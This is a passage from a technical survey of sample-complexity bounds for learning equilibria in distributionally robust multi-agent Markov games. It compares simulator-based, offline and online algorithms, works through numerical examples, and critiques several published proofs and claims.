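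After the T rounds, the policy for that state is a random mixture of the strategies played in them. Each agent's average observed payoff becomes its value for the state, and the algorithm uses that value at the preceding step.

### Why the errors stay small

Let ε₀ be the algorithm's error tolerance at one state and step. The proof has to control the bias of the batches, the agents' regret and how errors build up over the steps.

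**Bias.** On average, the backup of a batch of n samples differs from the true backup by at most

sp(u)/(2√n),

where sp(u) is the span of u. The proof starts from the integral form of the TV backup, min u + ∫ max{G(τ) − σ, 0} dτ, where G(τ) is the probability that the next state's value exceeds the lowest value by more than τ. For a single τ, the batch estimates G(τ) by a fraction of n samples, just as repeated tosses estimate the bias of a coin, and the average error of such a fraction is at most 1/(2√n). Subtracting σ and cutting off at zero can't increase the error. Integrating over an interval of length sp(u) then gives the bound.

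The number of states doesn't appear in this bound, although estimating a whole row accurately takes more samples when there are more states. The bound also holds for every row, including rows the learner never samples. A batch of sp(u)²/ε₀² next states therefore keeps the bias below ε₀/2 for all joint actions at once.

**Regret.** All the agents use the same batch, so an unlucky batch can cause errors for all of them at once. The proof still holds because the regret bound treats one agent at a time and requires only that the losses agent i would suffer from each of its actions don't depend on which action it draws. Wang checks this with a thought experiment. Before agent i draws, the others draw their actions and a simulator prepares a batch for every joint action. Agent i's draw then determines only which batch everyone sees, and the real algorithm needs to collect only that batch.

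Each round therefore uses n samples regardless of the number of agents, and the bound contains A_* instead of ΣA_i. The bound grows only logarithmically with the number of agents, because the guarantee must hold for all of them at once. After about A_*D²/ε₀² rounds, with high probability, every agent's recorded value is within ε₀ of what the agent gets by following the policy in the one-shot game, and no fixed action would give the agent more than its recorded value plus ε₀.

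Estimation errors add up over the steps but are not amplified. The payoffs at step h depend on estimated values from step h + 1. If those estimates are too high by at most c, the backups are also too high by at most c, because adding c to every value raises a backup by exactly c and lowering values never raises it. By the first step, the recorded value may exceed an agent's true worst-case return by up to (H − 1)ε₀, and the value of the best deviation may exceed the recorded value by up to the same amount. The equilibrium gap is then at most 2(H − 1)ε₀, which is below ε if ε₀ = ε/(2H).

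The rounds and the batch size both grow as 1/ε₀², or 4H²/ε². Multiplying them, and then summing over states and steps, gives

SA_*H⁵D⁴/ε⁴.

If every radius is zero, the backup is linear, one sample per round is enough and the bound falls to SA_*H⁵/ε². With robustness, the bound from this proof is larger by a factor of up to H²D²/ε². A more careful analysis of the same batches can't remove this factor, since Wang shows that their bias can be of order 1/√n. A better bound needs a different estimator or a different argument. Multilevel Monte Carlo, which has been used in single-agent robust Q-learning, removes the bias by drawing a random number of samples, but in the first version used there, the expected number was infinite.

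### What each method guarantees

The last column of this table gives the leading terms for eight agents, without constants or logarithms, with every radius (or θ) equal to 0.2:

| Method | Uncertainty set | Equilibrium | Bound | Eight agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR-NVI | TV, each joint action | Nash, correlated or coarse correlated | SH³D∏A_i/ε² | 781 billion |
| Robust-Q-FTRL | TV, averaged rows | Coarse correlated, averaged over independent policies | SH⁶DΣA_i/ε⁴ | 320 billion |
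| Jiao and Li | Contamination, each joint action | Coarse correlated | SH³ min{H, 1/θ} ΣA_i/ε² | 80 million |
| Wang | TV, each joint action | Coarse correlated | SA_*H⁵D⁴/ε⁴ | 500 billion |

Only DR-NVI and Wang's algorithm solve the same problem, so only their figures are directly comparable. Shi, Gai and colleagues note in a footnote that their own bound is not directly comparable with the others. All four methods need a simulator that can start from any state. Robust-Q-FTRL and Wang's algorithm choose their queries as the strategies change, while DR-NVI does not. Of these methods, only DR-NVI finds a Nash equilibrium.

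Shi, Gai and colleagues describe Robust-Q-FTRL as the first algorithm to break the curse of multiagency in robust Markov games, whatever the uncertainty set. Ma and colleagues had given a bound without the factor ∏A_i a year earlier, but only for very small uncertainty sets, so the claim is true only of methods that also work for larger sets. Shi, Gai and colleagues mention that restriction when they discuss the earlier work. Wang claims more narrowly that he knows of no earlier result for learning a robust coarse correlated equilibrium with the standard uncertainty set that avoids the factor ∏A_i for all radii and without assumptions about how well the data cover the game. The fictitious and contamination results don't contradict this, because they use different uncertainty sets.

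### The eight-agent case

Dividing one bound by the other shows that Wang's is smaller than DR-NVI's when

∏A_i/A_* > H²D³/ε².

In the running example, D = 5 and the right-hand side is 50,000. With five actions per agent, the left-hand side is 5⁶ = 15,625 for seven agents and 5⁷ = 78,125 for eight, so Wang's bound is smaller than DR-NVI's from eight agents on. It is 10,000 times larger with two agents and 39 times smaller with ten. A stricter target gap raises the right-hand side. At ε = 0.1 it is 1.25 million, and Wang's bound is smaller only with ten or more agents.

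Wang also states every parameter of the algorithm explicitly, so one can calculate how many samples it would actually draw. For eight agents and a failure probability δ of 0.05, the inputs are:

- The error allowed at each state and step is ε₀ = 0.5/(2 × 10) = 0.025.
- The logarithmic term is Λ = ln(8mA_*S(H − 1)/δ) = ln(5,760,000) ≈ 15.57.
- The limit on the span of the values at step h is d_h = 1 + 0.8 + … + 0.8^(10−h), which rises from 1 at the last step to 4.46 at the first.

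At each state, the algorithm then plays T_h = 256A_*d_h²Λ/ε₀² rounds with batches of n_h = d_{h+1}²/ε₀² next states. At the first step this means about 635 million rounds of 30,000 samples each, for every one of the 100 states. Over the nine steps that need samples, the sum of d_h²d_{h+1}² is about 1,507, and the total is

N = S · 256A_*Λ/ε₀⁴ · Σ d_h²d_{h+1}²
≈ 100 × 256 × 5 × 15.57/0.025⁴ × 1,507
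≈ 7.7 × 10¹⁵,

or about 8 × 10¹⁵ transitions. A simulator that returns a million transitions per second would take roughly 244 years. DR-NVI does no better once its own constants are included: those in its proof give about 5 × 10¹⁶ for the same game.

The 8 × 10¹⁵ samples are sufficient for the guarantee but not necessary. Wang's appendix proves an upper bound on the average bias that is half the one used to set the batch size, so batches a quarter as large would give the same guarantee and reduce the total to about 2 × 10¹⁵. The previous section's lower bound has a leading term of only 10 million for this game, so the number of samples actually needed could be far smaller than the number in either algorithm's guarantee.

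Storing the policy is also a problem. Jin and colleagues see an advantage in no-regret methods storing a list of individual strategies instead of a table of joint-action probabilities. But with Wang's parameters, the list for one state at the first step has 635 million rounds of 40 probabilities each, or about 25 billion numbers, while the table has 390,625. At these settings, the list is smaller than the table only with about sixteen or more agents, though a developer could shorten it by keeping a random sample of the rounds, with a small loss of accuracy.

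## Learning from recorded data and from live interaction

The sample bounds in the last two sections assume a simulator that can start from any state. A developer who has only a log of past play, or whose agents learn through live interaction, can't choose which states and joint actions to observe. The worst case may depend on states and joint actions missing from the data, so theorems for these settings either assume that the data cover the relevant ones or limit what the worst case may contain.

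### Two kinds of pessimism

Blanchet and colleagues study a log of n episodes, recorded in the nominal environment while the agents followed a fixed behaviour policy. A learned policy may lead to states and joint actions that are rare in the log, and the deployed environment may also differ from the nominal one. Their principle, double pessimism, takes the worst case over both sources of error. The algorithm fits a transition model to the log and forms a confidence region of models that are statistically close to it. It then values a policy π at

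min over P in the confidence region, min over P′ in the uncertainty set around P, of V(π; P′).

Suppose an agent can take action X or action Y, either of which can lead to a state worth 1 or a state worth 0, and the TV radius is 0.1. In the log, X reached the good state in 90% of 100 attempts, and Y in 88% of 10,000. If the confidence region extends two standard errors from each estimate, the agent values X at 0.90 − 0.06 − 0.10 = 0.74 and Y at 0.88 − 0.01 − 0.10 = 0.77, so it chooses Y. More data would shrink the first deduction but not the second, which accounts for how the deployed environment may differ from the logged one.

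In a game, the algorithm also has to estimate how much an agent could gain by deviating. Pessimism about the data could cause it to miss a profitable deviation, so Blanchet and colleagues value the best deviation using the most favourable model in the confidence region, while still taking the worst case over the uncertainty set around that model. The difference between this value and the doubly pessimistic value of following the policy is a surrogate for the equilibrium gap. The algorithm returns the joint policy that minimises the largest surrogate gap across agents.

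If the confidence region contains the nominal model, the true gap is never larger than the surrogate. This holds even when the log has few records of a deviation, in which case the surrogate stays large. The theorem covers only the amount of data needed, not the computation. Its target, a robust Nash equilibrium, is PPAD-hard to compute even when the model is known.

### What the log has to contain

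In a game, a log of good play is not enough to identify an equilibrium. Suppose two agents have always played X together, which leads to a state worth ½ to both. In one possible game, an agent that switches to Y alone reaches a state worth 0 to it, and in another it reaches a state worth 1. Both games produce the same log, but playing X together is an equilibrium only in the first. A single agent with a log of optimal play can match that play without knowing how bad the alternatives are.

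Qiwen Cui and Simon Du studied this problem for ordinary games in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (2022). This line of work led to a condition called unilateral coverage, which requires the log to cover some equilibrium and every joint policy in which one agent deviates from it. The log can omit joint actions in which two or more agents deviate at once. If there are ten agents with four actions each and the equilibrium is deterministic, the log needs to cover 1 + 10 × 3 = 31 joint actions per state, out of about a million. According to Blanchet and colleagues, unilateral coverage is necessary and sufficient for learning ordinary games efficiently from a log.

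Their robust version also requires the log to cover what happens under the other models in the uncertainty set. Let d_b(s, a) be the probability that the behaviour policy produces state s and joint action a at a given step. Let d(s, a) be the same probability when one agent deviates from the equilibrium and the transitions follow some model in the uncertainty set. The coverage coefficient C is the largest value of

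Σ d(s, a)²/d_b(s, a)

over all steps, agents, deviations and models in the set. It equals 1 if the log matches perfectly, and is infinite if the log can never contain something that the sum needs.

Blanchet and colleagues call this partial coverage, but with TV sets the data can leave out only joint actions, not states. A TV adversary can send play to any state with probability σ, so the behaviour policy must have some chance of reaching every state from the second step on. If it reaches a state in a fraction p of episodes, C is at least σ²/p. For example, C is at least 100 when σ = 0.1 and a state is reached once in 10,000 episodes. KL sets don't require the policy to reach every state, because they exclude events that are impossible under the nominal model, but the KL bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon.

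For total variation (TV) uncertainty sets, about C·S²H⁴∏A_i/ε² episodes are enough. In the running example with two agents (100 states, ten steps, five actions each and a target gap of 0.5), the bound is 10 billion episodes times C. It includes the number of joint actions, ∏A_i, even if the recorded data concentrates on the few that matter.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Tabular Self-Play for Offline Robust Reinforcement Learning*, improve on this for two players with opposed rewards. Their algorithm, RTZ-VI-LCB, combines robust value iteration with a data-based penalty for uncertain estimates. They also prove a lower bound showing that the algorithm's data requirement has the best possible dependence on the numbers of states and actions. Wang describes an extension to robust Nash equilibria with any number of players, in which the sum of the players' action counts,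 ΣA_i, replaces their product, ∏A_i.

The improvement is smaller than it looks, because the bound also contains a coverage coefficient defined over joint actions. With eight agents and five actions each, ΣA_i is 40. If the log covers all joint actions evenly, the coefficient is ∏A_i = 390,625, and the product is 40 times larger than ∏A_i alone. For a deterministic equilibrium, only 33 joint actions matter: the equilibrium one and the 32 that change a single agent's action. If the log covers only those, evenly, the coefficient is about 33 and the product is about 1,300. But collecting such a log deliberately requires already knowing the equilibrium. The result is most useful when existing controllers already play close to an equilibrium and have tried changes one agent at a time.

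### A state that training never visits

Agents that learn from live interaction can choose which actions to try. Theorists measure their learning by robust regret, the sum of the equilibrium gaps of the joint policies played over K episodes. If regret grows more slowly than K, the average gap approaches zero. The gaps are measured in worst-case returns, so regret can keep growing even while the agents earn the highest possible reward in training.

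Suppose two robots share a warehouse aisle for 11 steps. In training the aisle is always clear and robot 1 earns 1 per step. Robot 1's uncertainty set has a TV radius of 0.1 at the first transition and 0 afterwards, so in the worst case the aisle jams with probability 0.1 at that transition. Robot 1 earns nothing while the aisle is jammed. Only one of its ten manoeuvres clears the jam, and robot 2 can't help.

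If robot 1 knows the right manoeuvre, it loses only one step to a jam, and its worst-case return is 1 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 9 = 10.9. If it doesn't, the best it can do is try the ten manoeuvres in turn. Averaged over the ten possibilities for the right manoeuvre, this leaves 4.5 rewarded steps after a jam instead of 9, so the worst-case return is 10.45 and the gap is 0.45. Training never produces a jam, so the average gap never shrinks, and after a million episodes the regret is 450,000, even though robot 1 has received the maximum return of 11 in every episode. With a simulator that can start in the jammed state, ten queries would be enough to find the right manoeuvre.

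Zain Ulabedeen Farhat and co-authors prove that this kind of difficulty exists for TV sets in *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction*. In their game, the agents can escape from the bad state only by playing a secret joint action. They state that the regret of any algorithm is at least of order

σK · min{H, ∏A_i}.

The warehouse example shows that the linear growth in K is right, but the proof does not establish the factor ∏A_i. The equilibrium gap measures only what one agent can gain by changing its own action. If two or more agents choose the wrong action, no single agent can free the group, so the gap is zero even though everyone is stuck. With ten agents and four actions each, a random joint action has exactly one wrong component with probability 30/1,048,576, so a learner that picks its joint action for the bad state at random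 has almost no regret in this game. A game like the warehouse example, where the escape depends on one agent, supports a bound with the largest individual action count A_* in place of ∏A_i.

### Two ways to rule out the problem

One remedy is to assume that the lowest worst-case value at every step is zero. Miao Lu and co-authors introduced this condition, called vanishing minimal value, for a single agent in 2024. Farhat and colleagues guarantee it by assuming that each agent has failure states, where it earns nothing and which it cannot leave under the nominal model, whatever actions the agents take. For example, a robot might fall down a stairwell and stay there until the episode ends. The worst a TV adversary can do is send the robot down the stairs, and the learner knows that this outcome is worth zero without having to observe it.

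Adding a stairwell to the warehouse makes the learning problem easy because Robot 1's worst-case return is now 1 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 10, whatever it does in a jam. If a real jam occurs, the return is still guaranteed to be at least 10, but the robot no longer has any reason to learn how to clear the jam. The assumption suits systems in which the worst fault is total and permanent, but it is a poor fit when the designer wants agents to recover from faults.

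*Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* calls the vanishing-minimal-value assumption restrictive and avoids it by changing where the data comes from. Its agents collect episodes from models that the algorithm selects from the uncertainty set to approximate the worst case. In the warehouse, this would mean jamming the aisle on purpose in some training episodes. The approach does not need failure states, but someone has to be able to produce the faults safely.

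The other remedy is to restrict the support, the set of next states that have positive probability. *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2026) builds this restriction into the uncertainty set. Outcome probabilities can differ from those in the nominal model, but any outcome with zero probability there must keep zero probability. The set can therefore include models in which a rare skid becomes common, but none with a fault that is impossible in training. KL and chi-square sets have this property automatically.

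In the original warehouse, the support restriction leaves only the nominal model in the uncertainty set, so the robust guarantee is the same as the ordinary one. If the aisle instead jams in one training episode in 10,000, the set includes models in which the probability of a jam is as high as about 0.1. The robots then meet about 100 jams in a million training episodes, enough to learn the right manoeuvre. A support restriction therefore gives useful protection against rare faults that occur in training, but not against faults that the training environment leaves out.

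### An optimistic algorithm for live play

Farhat and colleagues call their algorithm MORNAVI, short for Multiplayer Optimistic Robust Nash Value Iteration. Before each episode, the algorithm uses the data collected so far to make a plan, and the agents then follow it.

1. Estimate each row of the nominal model by the observed frequencies. For a joint action that the agents have never tried in a state, use equal probabilities for all next states.
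2. Working backwards from the last step, compute an upper estimate of each agent's robust payoff for every state and joint action. This is the reward plus the robust backup plus a bonus, capped at H. Compute a lower estimate by subtracting the bonus instead.
3. At each state, find a Nash, correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium of the game whose payoffs are the upper estimates.
4. Play the resulting joint policy for one episode and add the observed transitions to the data.

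The bonus is large for joint actions with few observations, which raises their estimated value until the agents have tried them. MORNAVI's estimates are therefore optimistic where data is scarce, while the offline algorithm's estimate of its own policy's value is pessimistic. An online learner can correct an estimate that is too high by collecting more data. Both algorithms still take the worst case over the uncertainty set. The lower estimates don't affect play directly, but the TV version uses them to set the size of the bonus.

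For TV sets with failure states, the regret is at most of order

√(D·H²·S·K·∏A_i),

up to logarithmic factors, for all three kinds of equilibrium. Dividing by K gives the average gap, which falls to ε after about DH²S∏A_i/ε² episodes. Each episode has H transitions, so the total is SH³D∏A_i/ε², the same leading terms as for DR-NVI with a simulator. A policy picked at random from those the agents played then has an expected gap of about ε.

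In the two-agent example with a radius of 0.2, this comes to 5 million episodes, or 50 million transitions. The formula describes long runs, however. The proof also has a term that adds about H³S²∏A_i to the regret and hardly grows with K. In this example it is 250 million before constants and logarithms, and bringing its contribution to the average gap below 0.5 would take 500 million episodes. (The bonus as printed in the theorem would make this term much larger, because it divides by the square root of the number of observations where the proof divides by the number itself.)

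For KL sets, the algorithm needs no failure states, but the bound is far worse:

√(H⁴ · e^(2H²) · S·K·∏A_i/(σ² q)),

where σ is the smallest radius and q is the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal model. At a horizon of ten, e^(2H²) is e²⁰⁰, or about 7 × 10⁸⁶, so the bound gives no useful guarantee at that length. Farhat and colleagues attribute the exponential factor to the dual form of the KL backup and note that a factor of 1/q can replace it. The dependence on q has a practical meaning. Nature can make very rare events much more likely, and the agents have to wait a long time to observe those.

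### What the second lower bound leaves open

Farhat and colleagues also argue that the curse of multiagency remains even when the worst case stays within the nominal support. According to their second lower bound, there is a game on which every algorithm has regret of at least order √(K∏A_i). The number of episodes needed for a given average gap would then grow in proportion to the number of joint actions.

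The theorem applies only to robust Nash equilibria. Wang notes that exponential dependence on the number of agents is expected for Nash equilibria even in ordinary games, so the bound does not show that correlated or coarse correlated robust equilibria need ∏A_i samples.

The proof has a further problem, even for Nash equilibrium. It uses a one-step game in which one secret joint action pays every agent ½ + Δ on average and all others pay ½, then applies a standard result about how long it takes to find the best of ∏A_i options. That result measures regret against the best joint action, while the equilibrium gap allows only one agent to deviate. With eight agents and five actions each, only 32 of the 390,625 joint actions are one change away from the secret one. The rest are already Nash equilibria, though all except the secret one pay every agent less than it does. The argument is relevant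 to a team that wants the best joint outcome, but it doesn't establish the stated bound for equilibrium learning.

Farhat and colleagues argue informally that agents need to know the transition probabilities for every joint action before they can work out the worst case. Wang's algorithm from the previous section is a counterexample for coarse correlated equilibria, since it uses standard TV sets and never estimates all of these probabilities. But it needs a simulator, so it doesn't settle whether agents can avoid the factor ∏A_i when they learn from live interaction.

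### Decentralised learning and its limits

Ma and colleagues do avoid that factor in live play. After a transition, their robust V-learning updates an agent's value for a state using an estimate of the robust backup, whereas ordinary V-learning uses the value of the next state the agent observed. In the resulting equilibrium, the agents' actions may depend on the history of play.

The update requires an accurate estimate of the backup, which Farhat and colleagues describe as a powerful oracle. For a contamination set, one sampled next state and the lowest value of any state are enough to form the estimate, but KL and TV sets require a batch of next states sampled under the same joint action. An agent that doesn't see the others' actions can't sort its observations this way. If it pools them, it estimates the backup for a transition row averaged over the others' actions, which belongs to a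 different robust game.

The two theorems limit the diameter of the uncertainty set to ε/(SH²) and p_min/H, and both limits shrink quickly as the game grows. For a contamination set, the diameter is θ. The last column below uses the most favourable value of p_min, 1/S. The target gap in each case is 5% of the largest possible return.

| States | Horizon | Target gap ε | First limit | Second limit, at best |
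|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.00005 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 2.5 | 0.000001 | 0.00002 |

If a contamination set is as large as the first limit allows, something unforeseen happens in at most one episode in 200 in the smallest game and one in 20,000 in the largest. The second theorem allows more uncertainty, but its episode count is larger by a factor of 1/p_min². In the middle row, with five actions per agent, this raises the count from about a billion episodes to at least 10 trillion. The theorem also requires training to visit every state with positive probability, so it doesn't cover a fault like the warehouse jam.

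An example from the same paper shows how much these limits exclude. It is a two-player coordination game with five states and two steps, in which the transition probabilities depend on a parameter p. If the uncertainty set contains only values of p below 10/29, the only robust Nash equilibrium has both players choose their first action at the start. If it contains only values between 10/29 and ½, there are two, and in each the players choose different actions. If it contains both ranges, the equilibrium is the same as for the lower range. A designer who knows only that p is below ½ therefore needs robustness to decide what the players should do, but at ε = 0.1 the first theorem allows an uncertainty set with a diameter of at most 0.1/(5 × 2²) = 0.005.

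## Guarantees for large state spaces

The bounds so far grow with S, the number of states, and S grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe a state. A game with two racing cars has eight variables if each car has a position along the track, a position across it, a speed and a heading. With only 20 values per variable, the game has 20⁸ states, or about 26 billion. At the settings of the running example (ten steps, five actions per agent and 2,000 samples per row), DR-NVI would need about 10¹⁶ transitions, which would take about 400 years on a simulator that returns a million transitions per second.

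Function approximation replaces the table with a function class, a set of candidate functions of the state and the actions. The candidates may be weighted sums of known features or neural networks. The learner picks the candidate that fits the data best, so an observation in one state also changes its estimates for similar states. This requires assuming that the class contains the functions the theory relies on, which isn't necessary with a table.

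### Features of joint actions

In a linear Markov game, a known function φ turns each state and joint action into d numbers, called features, and the transitions and rewards are linear in them. Zheng and Lin (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation*, also require the features to be non-negative and to add up to 1. Then

P_h(s′ | s, a) = Σ_j φ_j(s, a) μ_{h,j}(s′),

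so every row mixes the same d unknown distributions, or factors, in known proportions. Agent i's uncertainty set lets each factor move by up to σ_i in TV distance. This is the r-rectangular structure from the section on uncertainty sets, here under the name d-rectangularity. The robust backup at any state and joint action is the same mixture of the factors' backups, so d backups per step are enough for the whole game.

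Some games need very few features. If the probability of an accident is proportional to the number of agents taking a risk, two features are enough for any number of agents. But an ordinary table is also a linear game, with one feature for every state and joint action. For 100 states and five actions per agent, the dimension d of that representation is:

| Agents | Joint features, S∏A_i | Separate features for each agent, S·A_* |
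|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,500 | 500 |
| 4 | 62,500 | 500 |
| 8 | 39,062,500 | 500 |

A bound in terms of d can therefore depend on the number of joint actions without showing it. Zheng and Lin study live interaction under the vanishing-minimal-value assumption. Their algorithm, DR-CCE-LSI, estimates the factors' backups by regression, adds an exploration bonus and plays a coarse correlated equilibrium of the resulting payoffs. Its regret over K episodes is of order dHD√K, which corresponds to d²H³D²/ε² transitions. (The formula treats the number of agents as a constant, although the bonus grows with the square root of that number.) In the two-agent example, this is 10 million transitions with ten features, but 625 billion with the 2,500 features of a table. MORNAVI, which uses a table directly, has a leading term of 50 million, so linear features give a smaller leading term here only if d is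 below about 22.

### Factors that the data cannot separate

The regret bound also requires conditions on the features, because a robust learner needs the worst case of each factor separately, whereas an ordinary learner has to predict only the mixture it observes.

Suppose that in one game an action mixes two factors equally, one always leading to a state worth 0 and the other to a state worth 1. With σ = ½ their backups are 0 and ½, so the action is worth ¼. In a second game, both factors lead to each state half the time, so both backups are 0 and the action is worth 0. Agents that see only the equal mixture observe the same transitions in both games, so they cannot determine which game they are in, however much nominal data they collect. Yet if they also have a safe alternative worth ⅛, they should choose the action in the first game and the alternative in the second.

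Zheng and Lin prove a related result for their own algorithm. In an example with three states, two actions and two steps, the total exploration bonus grows in proportion to K, so the general regret bound is useless. They restore the √K rate with three conditions:

- The feature map must not squeeze a full-dimensional set of states and actions into fewer than d dimensions.
- Any d linearly independent feature vectors must be independent by at least a fixed margin c.
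- The transition probabilities must have a density, so that no single state has positive probability.

It is hard to find a game that meets all three conditions. Features that vary continuously with the state fail the second, because two states can have features that differ by an arbitrarily small amount. Features that are constant over whole regions can meet it, but they seem to conflict with the first. The third excludes every game with finitely many states. It also excludes the single absorbing failure state that Zheng and Lin suggest for meeting the vanishing-minimal-value assumption. Their more general theorem doesn't need these conditions. It bounds the regret by the sum of the bonuses, which a developer can compute during training.

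Their simulation has five states and so falls outside the √K result too. Two players each choose 0 or 1, and x is the sum of their choices. With probability 0.1x each, play moves to a state that pays player 1 a reward of 1 per step or to one that does the same for player 2. It moves to a failure state with probability 0.1, and otherwise to a neutral state that pays both players 0.45. There are two rewarded steps. In training the two high-paying states are safe, while in the test environment they lead to failure with probability ρ before the last step. Raising x by one therefore changes each player's expected return by

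0.1(2 − ρ) − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.02 − 0.1ρ,

so choosing 1 is right when ρ is below 0.2 and wrong when it is above. If both players choose 1, each expects 0.85 at ρ = 0 and 0.65 at ρ = 1, compared with 0.81 at any ρ if both choose 0.

Zheng and Lin compared DR-CCE-LSI with NQOVI, a non-robust algorithm for linear games, across 100 random seeds. DR-CCE-LSI did better when the game was sensitive to the shift and worse when it wasn't. Zheng and Lin designed the states to create a conflict of interest, but the two players' expected returns are equal for every pair of actions, so the simulation tests robustness to a changed probability in an effectively cooperative game.

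### Separate features for each agent

Jingchu Gai and Laixi Shi take a different approach in *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games*. Each agent i has its own features φ_i(s, a_i), which depend on its own action but not on the others'. The assumption concerns the row that agent i faces after averaging over the other agents' actions:

Σ π_h(a_−i | s) P_h(s′ | s, (a_i, a_−i)) = Σ_j φ_{i,j}(s, a_i) μ_{i,h,j}(s′), where the first sum runs over a_−i.

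The factors μ_{i,h,j} may change when the other agents change their policies, but the features must stay fixed. The fictitious uncertainty set is a ball around this averaged row, so the learner never has to represent joint actions. In the tabular case, d is S·A_*, as in the last column above.

Gai and Shi's claim that this assumption is strictly weaker than a linear structure over joint actions is false for a fixed d, because they require the assumption to hold for every joint policy. Suppose agent 2's action alone decides whether the next state is X or Y, whatever the current state. Two joint features describe this game completely. But for agent 1, the probability of moving to X from each state depends on agent 2's policy there, which agent 2 can choose separately for every state. A fixed set of d features can reproduce all these combinations of probabilities only if d is at least the number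 of states.

The argument extends to any game. Suppose the other agents can affect agent i's next-state distribution at every state in some set. If agent i's feature vectors at those states were linearly dependent, the averaged rows would have to satisfy the same linear relation under every policy. But the other agents can break that relation by changing their behaviour in only one of the states. The vectors must therefore be independent, so there can be at most d of them. The theorem allows infinitely many states, but at each step the other agents can influence agent i's transitions in at most d of them. Two cars that can get in each other's way anywhere on a continuous track don't satisfy the assumption for any finite d. The argument wouldn't apply to a version of the assumption that covered only the policies the algorithm can produce, but the theorem doesn't use such a version.

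### From infinitely many states to a few sampled points

The simulator algorithm relies on a classical result about where to take measurements. For any compact set of feature vectors that spans all d dimensions, one can divide N samples among at most d(d + 1)/2 of the vectors so that the variance of a linear fit's prediction is at most about d/N at every point in the set.

The simplest case is fitting a straight line on the interval from 0 to 1, with features (1, x) and d = 2. If half the samples are at x = 0 and half at x = 1, the variance at x is proportional to (2 − 4x + 4x²)/N, which is 2/N at both ends and 1/N in the middle, so there is no need to sample anywhere else. With 20 features, each agent needs at most 210 points, even if there are infinitely many states.

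The rest of the algorithm follows Robust-Q-FTRL, except that each of the K learning rounds at a step draws about N next states at the chosen points only and fits the averaged transitions by regression. The theorem sets N to about H⁴d³/ε² and K to about H⁴/ε², so H steps give a total of

H⁹d³/ε⁴.

Each agent has its own list of points, so the total should apparently also contain a factor of m, which is missing from the printed formula.

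With ten features, ten steps and a gap of 0.5, the linear method's formula gives 16 trillion transitions. The corresponding formula for Robust-Q-FTRL with eight agents gives 320 billion at 100 states and grows in proportion to S, so the linear method has the smaller leading term only above about 5,000 states. The saving comes entirely from having good features, since with the 500 features of a table the linear method's figure would be 2 × 10¹⁸.

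### Collecting data from the worst case

For live interaction, Gai and Shi train the agents in worst-case models, as mentioned in the previous section. The algorithm submits its current value estimates, and the environment returns transitions from the worst model for those estimates. To learn about step h, the agents play the first h − 1 steps in this adversarial model and step h in the nominal model. The adversarial steps bring them to the states that matter in the worst case. Step h has to be nominal because only the nominal rows are linear in the features.

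The algorithm uses optimistic value estimates to update the policies, as MORNAVI does, and a separate set of pessimistic estimates to choose the adversarial model. The regret over T rounds is of order H²dA_*√T, and H⁴d²A_*²/ε² rounds are enough for a gap of ε.

Each round takes many episodes, though, because the algorithm collects N trajectories for every agent, step and learning iteration. The theorem sets both N and the number of iterations to T, so with m agents and H steps, T rounds take about mHT³ trajectories. For eight agents with ten features, five actions, ten steps and a gap of 0.5, T is 100 million and the total is about 8 × 10²⁵ trajectories. The regret includes only one equilibrium gap per round, so it doesn't measure what the agents lose while they collect the data.

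Gai and Shi motivate the protocol with robotics and autonomous driving, where developers already configure simulators to expose an agent's weaknesses. They usually do this by changing a physical parameter or staging a difficult scene. The theorem requires more precision, because each next state must be drawn from the worst distribution in a TV ball around the averaged row. A developer could, for example, draw many next states from the current state, discard the fraction σ_i with the highest value, and replace them with the worst state in the game. This requires sampling repeatedly from the same state and placing the system in at least one chosen state, which is most of what a generative model provides.

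So the protocol suits software simulators that developers can perturb but can't start in an arbitrary state, and perhaps test tracks where faults are safe to inject. It doesn't suit agents that learn while deployed, or faults that developers can't trigger on demand in a physical system. The paper contains proofs but no experiments.

### RoMEX-φ and the dual function

Linear methods need features to be given in advance, whereas deep reinforcement learning usually learns them. The RoMEX-φ algorithm of Ghosh and colleagues allows any function class in principle, including neural networks. (The φ refers to a family of distance measures, not to features.) The algorithm covers TV, KL and chi-square sets, but only under the support restriction described in the previous section, with failure states in the case of TV.

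At each state and joint action, the TV backup requires a search for the best cap α on the next state's value. RoMEX-φ instead trains a dual function g(s, a) that outputs the cap. Training maximises the average of the dual expression over all recorded transitions. If g is flexible enough, this single optimisation gives the same result as a separate search at every point. Using g also removes the need for batches, because once g is fixed, a single next state gives an unbiased estimate of the dual expression.

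Before each episode, the algorithm does the following:

1. For every deterministic joint policy in a candidate set, work backwards from the last step. At each step, fit g to the recorded transitions, then fit a value function f by least squares to the reward plus the resulting dual estimate. The squared difference between the two sides is the fitted robust Bellman error.
2. Give each agent a payoff for that joint policy, equal to the fitted value at the start minus a penalty for excess Bellman error.
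3. Treat the candidate policies as the actions of a one-shot game with these payoffs, and ask an equilibrium solver for a Nash, correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium.
4. Play the equilibrium for one episode in the nominal environment and add the transitions to the data.

The design adapts MAMEX, a non-robust algorithm that Nuoya Xiong and co-authors published in 2024. The penalty seems to have no effect as Ghosh and colleagues define it, although they say that it guides exploration. It measures how much worse f fits the data than the best function in the class, but f is already the best-fitting function. The payoffs are then only fitted values, and nothing draws the agents towards joint policies that they have rarely tried. If an untried policy starts with a low fitted value, the agents may never play it.

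### Where the joint actions reappear

The regret bound for TV sets is of order

M√K + HM + C_cov·H·B²·√(KL) + ε_dual.

B bounds the dual expression and is of order HD. L is the logarithm of the number of candidate value functions, dual functions and policies, and ε_dual measures how closely the class of dual functions can match the best possible one. M is the robust multi-agent decoupling coefficient. It is the smallest number, at least 1, for which

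Σ_k (predicted value − true robust value) ≤ E/λ + λM + cHM

for every λ > 0. The sum runs over the policies played, c is a constant, and E adds up the squared robust Bellman errors of each value function on the data from earlier episodes. A small M means that a function which fits past data can't be badly wrong about the next policy for long.

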